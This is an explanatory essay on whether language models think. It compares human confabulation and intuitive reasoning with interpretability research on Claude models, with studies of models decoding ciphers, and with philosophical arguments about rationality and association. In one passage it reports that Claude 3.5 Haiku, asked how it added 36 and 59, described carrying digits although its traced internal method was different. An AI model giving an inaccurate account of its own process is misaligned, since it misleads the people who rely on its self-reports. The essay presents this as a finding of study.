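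GPT-2 is now an old model, and current ones rarely make such crude mistakes in a short passage. In 2019, before developers built reasoning models, Constantin suspected that deliberate reasoning was generally beyond machine learning. Her point about people doesn't depend on GPT-2's mistakes or on that suspicion. A person can read or write a page of text without asking whether it makes sense.

In *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?*, the blogger Raemon asked whether he was "just GPT-2", since most of his thinking seemed to him to consist of moving from one idea to a nearby associated one. To test this on deliberate thinking, he tried the bat-and-ball puzzle. He first thought of 10 cents, then remembered reading that the answer was 5 cents. To make himself solve the puzzle instead of recalling the answer, he changed the total to $2.25 and the difference to $2.00. This time he thought of 25 cents,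 distrusted it, wrote out the equation and got 12.5 cents. Once he had remembered to do the algebra, even that felt like a string of quick associations.

Raemon did notice one thing in his own thinking that he thought GPT-2 lacked: a recurring check on whether a recent thought was bad. Sometimes the check was an imagined colleague telling him to use his brain. If he is right, deliberate thinking may use much the same steps as fast thinking but be more reliable because something interrupts the steps and tests them. However, his evidence is only his observation of his own mind, and people are often wrong about why they think what they think.

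### Reasons people make up

People sometimes sincerely give made-up explanations of their own behaviour, which is called confabulation. Psychologists have shown this by influencing people's choices, or secretly changing them, and then asking for their reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe the best-known example in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to prefer the one furthest to the right, and chose it almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, so they work out what would plausibly have caused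 a choice, much as they would when explaining someone else's.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this reading and argues that sceptics mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. The objection has some force. A shopper who says one pair of stockings felt softer may be accurately reporting how it felt to her. She doesn't know that its position made it feel softer, but she could hardly learn that through introspection. She would need to see what happened when someone rearranged the stockings.

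The experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, is harder to explain in this way. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

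People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these cases. Even when Johansson and colleagues included people who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no higher than 26%. The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some of their reasons cannot have been the real ones, because they mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the substituted woman had. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotional as those for genuine choices. Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people had noticed and were too polite to mention it.

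The result extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly swapped the samples. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has defended language models by comparing them to people. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that people always confabulate, that confabulation is typical of human memory, and that models do something just like it.

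The comparison is good in that people in these experiments and models that state falsehoods both produce something plausible without checking it, and neither need be lying. But the experiments are about people's explanations of their own choices, so a closer match in a model would be a false account of how it did a sum. An invented source is a false claim about the outside world, and we can learn little from the photograph experiment about how often people make those. The participants also had little reason to suspect that the photograph in their hand was not the one they had just picked. Their failure to check shows that people rely on things usually being what they seem, which is sensible when nobody is tricking them.

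### What makes people stop and check

Constantin wrote about people who are *not concentrating*. She had the same brain when she overlooked the unicorns' horns and when she counted them. So even if she is right that people on autopilot resemble GPT-2, human thought in general may not, because people can leave autopilot. Whether the comparison extends to human thought in general depends on what makes them leave it.

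Ball and Richardson describe a theory by the psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson in which people continually monitor how well their thinking is going. An answer comes with a stronger or weaker "feeling of rightness", and people are more likely to think again when the feeling is weak. This monitoring is part of metacognition, which also includes the sense of not knowing something.

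Answers that come quickly feel more right, and people reflect on them less. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, tested whether this depends on how fast people think of an answer or how fast they can enter it. They varied how long it took to enter the answer and found no effect on how right it felt or on later reflection. The feeling therefore seems to depend on how easily people think of the answer, and in the bat-and-ball problem the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind easily.

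A conflict between two possible answers can also prompt people to check. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (Białek, 2023) describes experiments by Wim De Neys that compared puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to puzzles whose tempting answer was right. People were slower and less confident on the first kind, and brain areas involved in holding back a response were active even when they got the puzzle wrong. Apparently many had noticed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to change their answer.

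Confidence is a poor guide to when to check. André Mata, whose experiments Ball and Richardson also review, found that people were about as confident in their wrong answers to Frederick's puzzles as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. They were more confident still when they had solved the puzzles correctly, so confidence is somewhat informative, but someone who checks only when they feel unsure will miss many mistakes.

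A warning from someone else can make people doubt their first answer. In some of their studies, Meyer and Frederick told participants that the answer wasn't 10 cents, which raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 23 percentage points compared with people who weren't told. But many still failed, and Byrd reports that nearly half of one online group stuck to 10 cents. Meyer told the CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, where he works, that first conclusions can be "very sticky" even when simple logic contradicts them.

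These results support the reply to Constantin but also limit it. People can stop and check their answers, and some do so without a prompt. But a person who can check may not do so, or may keep the answer even if the check contradicts it.

### Language models on the same puzzles

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave OpenAI's models puzzles like Frederick's and trick questions like the one about Moses and the Ark (*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, 2023). Among the models before ChatGPT, the larger and more fluent ones gave more of the tempting wrong answers that people give. The two ChatGPT models, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly answered correctly. They often wrote out intermediate steps, but they remained accurate when the researchers prevented this.

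That last result looks like the correct intuitions that Bago and De Neys found in people. The new models had become better at answering straight away, without visibly correcting a first answer. But the bat-and-ball puzzle is all over the internet, usually with its solution, so a model may have learned the two together, as Raemon had. Changing the prices prevents a model from repeating "5 cents", but it could still apply a memorised recipe of subtracting and then halving.

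A better test keeps the familiar look of a puzzle but changes what it asks. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00. The ball then costs 10 cents, and anyone who recites the famous answer of 5 cents will be wrong. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered simple school-level problems in a similar way and found that changing one phrase could cut the scores of leading models, including the reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60%. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that writing out many steps doesn't ensure that a model has read the question properly.

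People make this kind of mistake too. In a classic puzzle, a group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and a description of one member, Dan, makes him sound like an engineer. He is still more likely to be a lawyer, because there are so many more of them. Ball and Richardson describe experiments with an altered version, in which the researchers first picked two lawyers and two engineers and drew Dan from those four. The numbers 995 and 5 then no longer matter, but many people still use them, misapplying a rule they learned as the correction to a famous mistake.

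Someone who answers 5 cents to the altered bat-and-ball puzzle has done the same. Checking the answer against the question reveals this error as easily as the original one, because a $1.00 bat and a 5-cent ball cost $1.05 together.

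## A model adds 36 and 59, and what happens before a token appears

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a network while it produces an answer, and they can sometimes tell from these whether the model worked the answer out or recalled it. A team at Anthropic has done this for sums as simple as 36 + 59. Some critics think that a language model, by its nature, only moves from one likely word to the next, whatever researchers find this way.

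### The random walk

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a model's answer as a random walk on a graph, which is a network of points joined by arrows. Each point is a token, and each arrow has a probability that the model learned from its training text. The walk starts where the user's question ends and follows one arrow after another, each picked at random according to the probabilities.

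Such a walk mostly stays among common phrases and framings. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, this steadiness only reflects how people usually write, though a reader may take it for a belief. The model's conclusion is wherever the walk stops. True and false statements come from the same draw, and nothing in the process marks the true ones, so the researchers regard hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a normal result of how models work. A bigger model has more accurate probabilities but works the same way. Connecting it to documents or a search engine makes it, in their words, "more convincing rather than more knowing".

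They go on to compare human judgement with a model's output in seven stages, and find a difference at each one:

- Grounding: people start from what they see, hear and feel among other people, while a model starts from text.
- Parsing: people take in a situation as a set of objects, people and intentions, while a mechanical rule cuts a model's text into tokens.
- Experience: people draw on remembered events, learned concepts and an early sense of how objects and minds behave, while a model draws on statistical associations between words.
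- Motivation: emotions and goals direct human thinking, while a model has no aims of its own.
- Causality: people reason about what causes what and what would have happened otherwise, while a model relies on correlations in text.
- Metacognition: people can notice that they are unsure and withhold judgement, while a model has no such monitor and must always produce something.
- Value: a person's judgement expresses what they care about and has consequences for them, while a model has nothing at stake.

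Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry largely about the people who use these systems. Someone who receives a finished, fluent answer can feel that they know something without having weighed any evidence, even when the answer is right. They call this condition "Epistemia". It could be a problem however models work, since a person who copies an answer from a knowledgeable friend hasn't weighed the evidence either, so the claim that the model itself evaluates nothing needs separate support.

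### What the walk leaves out

The random-walk description can't provide that support, because it fits every source of text. By the chain rule, a human writer's text has next-token probabilities just as a model's does. If a maths teacher writes "36 + 59 =" on the board, the next thing she writes is very probably 95, and a pocket calculator shows 95 with a probability of practically 1. Both can be described as walks on a graph of tokens, but that description leaves out the addition that produced the answer.

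The graph also doesn't show how much computation goes into the probabilities. If the points were single tokens and the arrows had fixed probabilities, the next token would depend only on the current one, and a model would make the same predictions after every "the". Quattrociocchi and colleagues avoid this by making the probabilities depend on the whole text so far, but then the arrows change with every text.

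Each point could instead stand for a whole text, but there would be far too many points. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible texts of ten tokens. Llama 3's training text has 15 trillion tokens, so it contains at most 15 trillion stretches of that length. Most of the possible texts are gibberish, but most sensible texts longer than a sentence or two are also new. A model can't look up what usually follows a text that nobody has written before, so it has to calculate the probabilities from something more general. It finishes this calculation before each step of the walk, and the dispute is about whether the calculation resembles thinking.

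Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that the calculation uses correlations between words and has no representation of the world or of causes. Evidence from inside the network can count against those claims.

Some of the seven differences are clearly real. A language model has no childhood memories and loses nothing by being wrong. But a child who doesn't care about the answer can still add 36 and 59, so at least some kinds of thinking don't require motivation. The parsing difference unfairly compares the finished result of human perception with a model's first step, which is like judging human sight by the retina alone.

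### How researchers trace a calculation

The neurons of a language model are its smallest calculating units. Most respond to many unrelated things, so researchers learn little by examining them one at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the stand-in a replacement model. It swaps part of the original network for a component that gives roughly the same results but is easier to interpret.

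For Haiku, that component has 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active only occasionally, often for a reason people can recognise, such as a particular word, a rhyming sound or a sum that ends in 5. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given input, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. They then drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings to produce a diagram of the steps from the input to the next token.

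The diagram shows what the stand-in does, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues strengthen or weaken a group of features in the original model while it runs, and see whether the output changes as the diagram implies. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely in human brains.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even then, the diagrams cover a small part of what the model does. The stand-in doesn't match the original exactly, and it doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each point, which may be an important part of the calculation. The researchers also chose the labels and groups themselves, though they did so before measuring the effects of their changes. They present their examples as proof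 that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but say they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku calculates 36 + 59, although there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and a model could memorise them. It runs two calculations side by side, unlike the method children learn at school. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

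This works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If the estimate is wrong by less than 5, the right answer is the closest number with the right last digit. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The method involves no carrying because the tens come from the estimate.

Part of the method is memory. The network appears to have stored the last digits of single-digit sums, much as people memorise that 6 + 9 is 15. But the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. One is a table of astronomical observations where each one lasts about 39 minutes, so if an observation starts at 6 minutes past the hour, the model has to predict an end time of 45 minutes past. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 =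 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead.

The model couldn't date a journal just by associating the written sum "36 + 59" with its answer. The reference also contains no instruction to add, so something in the network has to identify that a sum is needed. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how it does this. They did find that the model can use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but when the text shows that a multiplication follows, they also feed into the calculation of 27.

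The researchers then asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. After it answered, they asked how it had got there. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced this conversation, they found the same estimate and last-digit calculation as before, not the schoolbook method the model had described.

This kind of false statement comes closest to human confabulation. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it learned to add by whatever method improved its predictions, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses to later research at Anthropic,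 Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the model's answer with the experiment on switched photographs.

A person who adds on paper and says "I carried the one" is usually right, though, because they followed the steps deliberately and can remember them. Haiku gave its answer in one word, with no written steps to look back on. Its false explanation shows that a model can be badly wrong about how it got an answer even when the answer is right, but it isn't evidence that Haiku didn't calculate the sum.

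### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line comparing the man's hunger to that of "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until it neared the end of the line and only then look for a word that rhymed.

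When the researchers weakened the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote towards "habit" instead, changing the earlier words of the line as well as the last one. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers also forced in words of their own. After a first line about the silver moon, strengthening a feature for "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 poems, the model ended its line on the forced word 70% of the time, occasionally with odd results, such as a chatbot that tried to be "helpful and green". In the poem where they tried the change at every position, it worked only at the line break.

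The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the stand-in may have lacked the right features.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a conclusion as the place where a walk stops. In these poems, the model selected a line's ending first, and that choice influenced the words leading up to it. In this respect, the model resembled Boris the Brave's driver with a planned route. Planning an ending doesn't show that a model evaluates whether what it writes is true, since a line can rhyme and still be nonsense.

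### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Evidence from 2026 covers newer models and more kinds of task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ask whether some of the information inside a model plays the same role as certain information in the human brain. According to global workspace theory, most of what the brain does is automatic, but a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. People can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The theory is about consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models experience anything.

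Their tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, looks for words that the model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. At each layer and each position in the text, the network holds a long list of numbers. The lens measures how small changes to that list affect the model's output on average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* with the subscripts ℓ and *t* is the list at layer ℓ and position *t*. The other *h* is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one, and the model calculates its next-token probabilities from it. The fraction measures how much the second list changes when the first one does. Averaging it over a thousand texts picks out what generally makes a word more likely, rather than what happened to do so in one text. The researchers can use this average to turn the numbers at any layer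 into a ranked list of words.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. None of the calculation appeared in the text the model wrote, but partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words such as "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it showed the rest of "crookedly", which the model was about to write.

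Gurnee and colleagues also changed these unspoken words to see whether they mattered. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" on the way. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Similar replacements in 50 two-step questions produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the intermediate word took effect at an earlier stage of the network than replacing the answer, which suggests that the pattern for "spider" does not already contain the answer 8 and that the model uses it before working out the number of legs. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 appeared at successively later layers.

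Some of what a model does doesn't depend on these words. When a model reads a Spanish passage, the lens shows "Spanish". After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. In another test, the researchers suppressed the most active of these words throughout the text. The model could still judge the sentiment of a sentence and answer multiple-choice questions of fact, but it became much worse at translating, decoding ciphers and answering two-step questions. Its performance on school maths problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read its intermediate results in the text it had written.

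This resembles the difference between fast and deliberate thinking in people, but Gurnee and colleagues can't say in advance which tasks will need the unspoken words. They suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as those that don't need them, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks survive when the words are suppressed. The lens can also find only concepts that have a single-token name, it doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers.

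Anthropic ran the original experiments on its own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads research on how language models work internally at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's model. In commentary that Anthropic invited, he says he is persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but is not persuaded of all the finer details.

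Dehaene and colleagues point to an important difference from the brain, where loops of activity can sustain a thought for as long as it is needed. In a language model, each token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers. To think for longer, the model has to write something down and read it back.

### Ciphers and likely sentences

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Someone who decodes a message by following the rule does the same thing to every letter, whatever the message says. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words,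 it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

GPT-4 also did better on tasks that are common on the internet. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which is by far more common online than a shift of 12. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

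That wrong answer has something in common with the right one. Both have nine words and start with W, their first four words have the same lengths, and "not" comes fourth in each. GPT-4 seems to have picked up part of the message and filled in the rest with a likely sentence. Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine new evidence with prior expectations, shows why this would happen:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

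For a solver that decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how likely the sentence is. An unreliable solver has to rely on expectations too. If its partial decoding favours a rare sentence over a common one by 3 to 1, but the common one is 100 times more common, the combined odds favour the common sentence by about 33 to 1. People also use expectations to read bad handwriting, and it usually helps them. It is a poor way to decode a cipher, which a careful person could decode letter by letter.

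A later study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers. The model got nothing right for most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out intermediate steps. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better than earlier models on many tests. But in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1 was still more accurate on all four tasks, including shift ciphers and reversing words, when the answer was likely text than when it was unlikely. Newer reasoning models may have reduced this difference further, but o1's results show that training for reasoning doesn't automatically remove the influence of pre-training.

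This complicates Scott Alexander's argument from evolution. McCoy and colleagues also compare training with evolution, but to show that the goal that shaped a system can still affect it. People, for example, may get back pain partly because their bodies derive from those of animals that walked on four legs. A model decoding a cipher may likewise be calculating something other than likely text, and still favour likely text when the calculation is weak.

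People's reasoning also has weak points that models share. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 42 openly available models on the same everyday reasoning questions. When the gap between a model's scores for competing answers was one standard deviation larger, people answered correctly about five percentage points more often, and allowing for how common the wording was made almost no difference. But as with the brain recordings, people and models could find the same questions easy while using different methods.

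### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether good predictions lead a model to the laws behind them. They trained a network of the kind used in language models on simulated orbits of planets, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then gave it some further training to estimate the force acting on a planet. According to Newton's law of gravitation, that force is

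$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the *m*'s are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's estimates didn't follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit the estimates, they got formulas that made no physical sense and that varied with the sample of planets. The network seemed to have learned separate tricks for predicting orbits, with no general law that it could apply to forces.

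The result is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require an accurate understanding of causes. The same is true of people, since astronomers were good at predicting the planets' movements long before Newton explained them. But this network had seen only orbits, while a language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can apply Newton's formula when someone asks for a force, although that alone wouldn't show that it had worked out the law from data.

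By contrast, training to predict text gave Haiku a piece of arithmetic general enough to work in a sum, a table and a journal reference. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a model has learned a general method or a collection of tricks.

### What each side can conclude

A sceptic can reasonably say that a fluent, correct answer doesn't prove that a model used a sound method, and that the model's own explanation can't settle whether it did. The sceptic can also predict from the ciphers that models will be least reliable when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. But the random walk doesn't show that a model never calculates or plans. The claim that models only track which words go together is hard to reconcile with the *Polymer* reference. Even the claim that they have no internal monitor is doubtful, because Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that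 distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

Someone who believes that models think can point out that changing a model's intermediate results changes its answer, and that a model can choose the end of a line in advance. These abilities go beyond a pocket calculator's, since a calculator can't recognise that a journal reference calls for a sum. But they don't justify assuming that a model produced any particular answer this way. For example, GPT-4 could follow a cipher's rule for one message and guess at the next.

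Calculating an answer is also different from checking it. In the diagram of 36 + 59, the estimate supplies the tens and the last-digit calculation supplies the ones, and neither is used to check the other. The diagram may leave out a check elsewhere in the network. But when Lindsey and colleagues forced in the wrong last digit for the *Polymer* reference, the model predicted 1998, with that digit uncorrected.

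## A model told that Baltimore is not in Texas, and whether it can respond to a reason

A user asks a language model for the capital of Texas, and the model says it is Baltimore. The user replies that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model apologises and withdraws the claim.

The user has given a good reason to withdraw the claim that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, because a state's capital is inside the state. A person who withdrew the claim for that reason would be making an inference. But people often apologise after being corrected, so the model might produce an apology by association, whatever the correction was. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that a model can use an intermediate result, but they did not show that it accepts one thought because another supports it.

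### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT can't be moved by a reason because it doesn't think at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Both can be true only if ChatGPT doesn't think. A rational thinker, in their sense, usually makes correct inferences. An inference is correct if its starting beliefs guarantee the conclusion or count as evidence for it.

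They support the first premise by imagining a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, so that none of its beliefs supports any other. They say it would be better to assume that it isn't a thinker than to call it an extremely irrational one. The premise allows for ordinary mistakes, such as answering 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle, because it only describes what thinkers are like by and large.

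The second premise depends on what evidence ChatGPT has. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) report in *How LLMs Might Think* that Stoljar and Zhang hold that ChatGPT's starting beliefs would always be about statistical patterns among English tokens. Drawing conclusions about the world from these beliefs would confuse words with the things they name, which philosophers call a use-mention fallacy. The word "Baltimore" has nine letters, for example, but the city doesn't. ChatGPT might also draw correct conclusions about tokens, but Stoljar and Zhang don't think that would help much, since it would still be reasoning only about words.

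This premise seems too hasty. People also learn about distant cities from words, and they can do so because the writers knew something about those cities. If a defender replied that human readers already understand the words, the argument would depend on whether a model can learn what words mean from text alone. That is the subject of a better-known argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and Stoljar and Zhang present their own argument as different from it.

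In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) says it is "tricky" to determine whether a model's beliefs would be about words or the world, but he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world. He describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. A game board is much simpler than Texas, but the network was using information about the board, not just about which moves tend to follow each other.

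### A bad inference is still an inference

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. An irrational system makes incorrect inferences, but those are still inferences, and making inferences is a way of thinking. So if ChatGPT were irrational, that would show that it does think.

To defend the middle step, they argue that an incorrect inference is still an inference, unlike "kosher bacon", which isn't really bacon. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

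But the teacher's student is a much easier case than Stoljar and Zhang's imagined thinker, who gets nothing right, because the student presumably reasons well enough elsewhere. If nothing a student wrote was ever relevant to the question, the teacher might well doubt that the student was reasoning. Gottlieb and colleagues have a partial answer in a theory by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who hold that a mind can have a built-in rule of inference even if errors usually prevent it from following the rule. Such a mind could reason even if it nearly always failed. That makes the first premise doubtful as a general truth, but we would still need evidence that ChatGPT has such a rule.

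A rock is neither rational nor irrational, because it makes no inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues call such things arational, and they think language models are probably arational too. Unlike Stoljar and Zhang, they think an arational system might still think.

### Association, and a test for it

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think, they probably think only by association. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world, and admit that this is controversial. They count association as real thinking because people describe it that way. Someone who hears "unscrupulous" may say "That made me think of lawyers" without having judged that lawyers are unscrupulous.

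An association is a link that makes one thought bring up another without any rule or reason connecting them. Gottlieb and colleagues illustrate this with Mandelbaum's example of someone who eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, vomits, and afterwards feels sick at the smell of it. Learning that someone had poisoned that fish doesn't get rid of the feeling, even though it is an excellent reason not to blame lutefisk.

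Two kinds of experience can change an association. In extinction, one half of the pair keeps appearing without the other. A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings will stop salivating if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Under a test proposed by Gottlieb and colleagues, a move from one thought to another is probably associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and nothing else, including reasons, can. They include "directly" because brain damage can disrupt any kind of thinking, so its effects don't show which kind it was.

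The test works well for nausea, but people also resist reasons in cases that don't look like association. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes beliefs that give people a sense of unity and security, and that people hold on to even when they recognise evidence against them. Someone may have reached such a belief by reasoning and may go on drawing conclusions from it. So Gottlieb and colleagues need to show both that reasons fail to change a model and that the methods that do change it are forms of extinction or counterconditioning.

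### Four ways to change the answer

Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways to change a model's behaviour, all of which could be used on the model that treats Baltimore as the capital of Texas.

A developer could continue the model's pre-training on text in which "The capital of Texas is" comes before "Austin". Each example would make "Baltimore" a little less probable. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction. Their example is a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which would stop putting "furiously" after "sleep" if it were then trained on all of Wikipedia.

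The developer could instead fine-tune the model, for example by having people rate its answers and give "Baltimore" a low score. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning, because the low score discourages the answer much as a shock discourages a behavior in a dog. They don't assume the model feels anything.

The user could also raise the model's temperature setting, which makes it choose less likely tokens more often. The model might then sometimes output "Austin" or "Dallas". Gottlieb and colleagues say this doesn't change the model's thinking directly. They compare it to using electrodes to make a person think of food whenever that person tries to solve an equation.

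They are probably right about temperature, but their classification of training is less convincing. A low score may resemble a shock, but the resemblance doesn't show what kind of process the score changed. A student who gets low marks for invalid proofs may stop writing them because the marks are unpleasant, or because the student has learned to see what is wrong. Through next-token training, Haiku learned a method of addition that works in a table of astronomical observations. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves warn that a network made of associative links could still support thinking that isn't associative, and the same caution should apply to how developers train the network.

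The fourth method is chatting, which they consider the hardest case for their view. In their example, a model is given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, then asked what goes with 4. It can answer 9, which fits the rule *y* = 2*x* + 1. They accept that this looks like learning, but not much like associative learning, especially if the model is using a rule.

That concession creates a problem for their argument, although they don't say so. Their test applies only if extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change what a model does. If chatting is a third way, the test doesn't apply, even if chatting doesn't work by giving reasons. So they need to claim that chatting doesn't really change the model's moves from thought to thought, and they do say that it is "a bit forced" to speak of changing a model whose weights are frozen.

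### Whether frozen weights rule out reasons

Gottlieb and colleagues also argue that, because a model's weights are frozen, a chat can't give it a reason to act on. They distinguish a reason *for* doing something from the reason somebody does it. Being healthy is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child may eat them only to please a parent. "Baltimore is not in Texas" is a reason to withdraw the claim, but the model may not have withdrawn it for that reason.

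The argument continues in three steps:

1. To act for a reason, a thinker has to believe it.
2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights.
3. A chat doesn't change the weights, so the model can't come to believe what the user says in it.

It follows that the model can't have withdrawn its claim for the reason that Baltimore is not in Texas. Philosophers disagree about whether a reason is a belief, a proposition or a fact, but Gottlieb and colleagues point out that the first step of the argument holds on all three views.

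The second step is the weak point because Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the idea that beliefs are in the weights, but Chalmers says this only about lasting beliefs, such as his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even while asleep. He distinguishes these from judgements he actively makes at a particular moment, such as that France has won more medals than Australia. In a network, he says, the weights would hold lasting beliefs and the activations would hold active judgements. Activations are temporary numbers the network calculates while it runs, and they change with every token.

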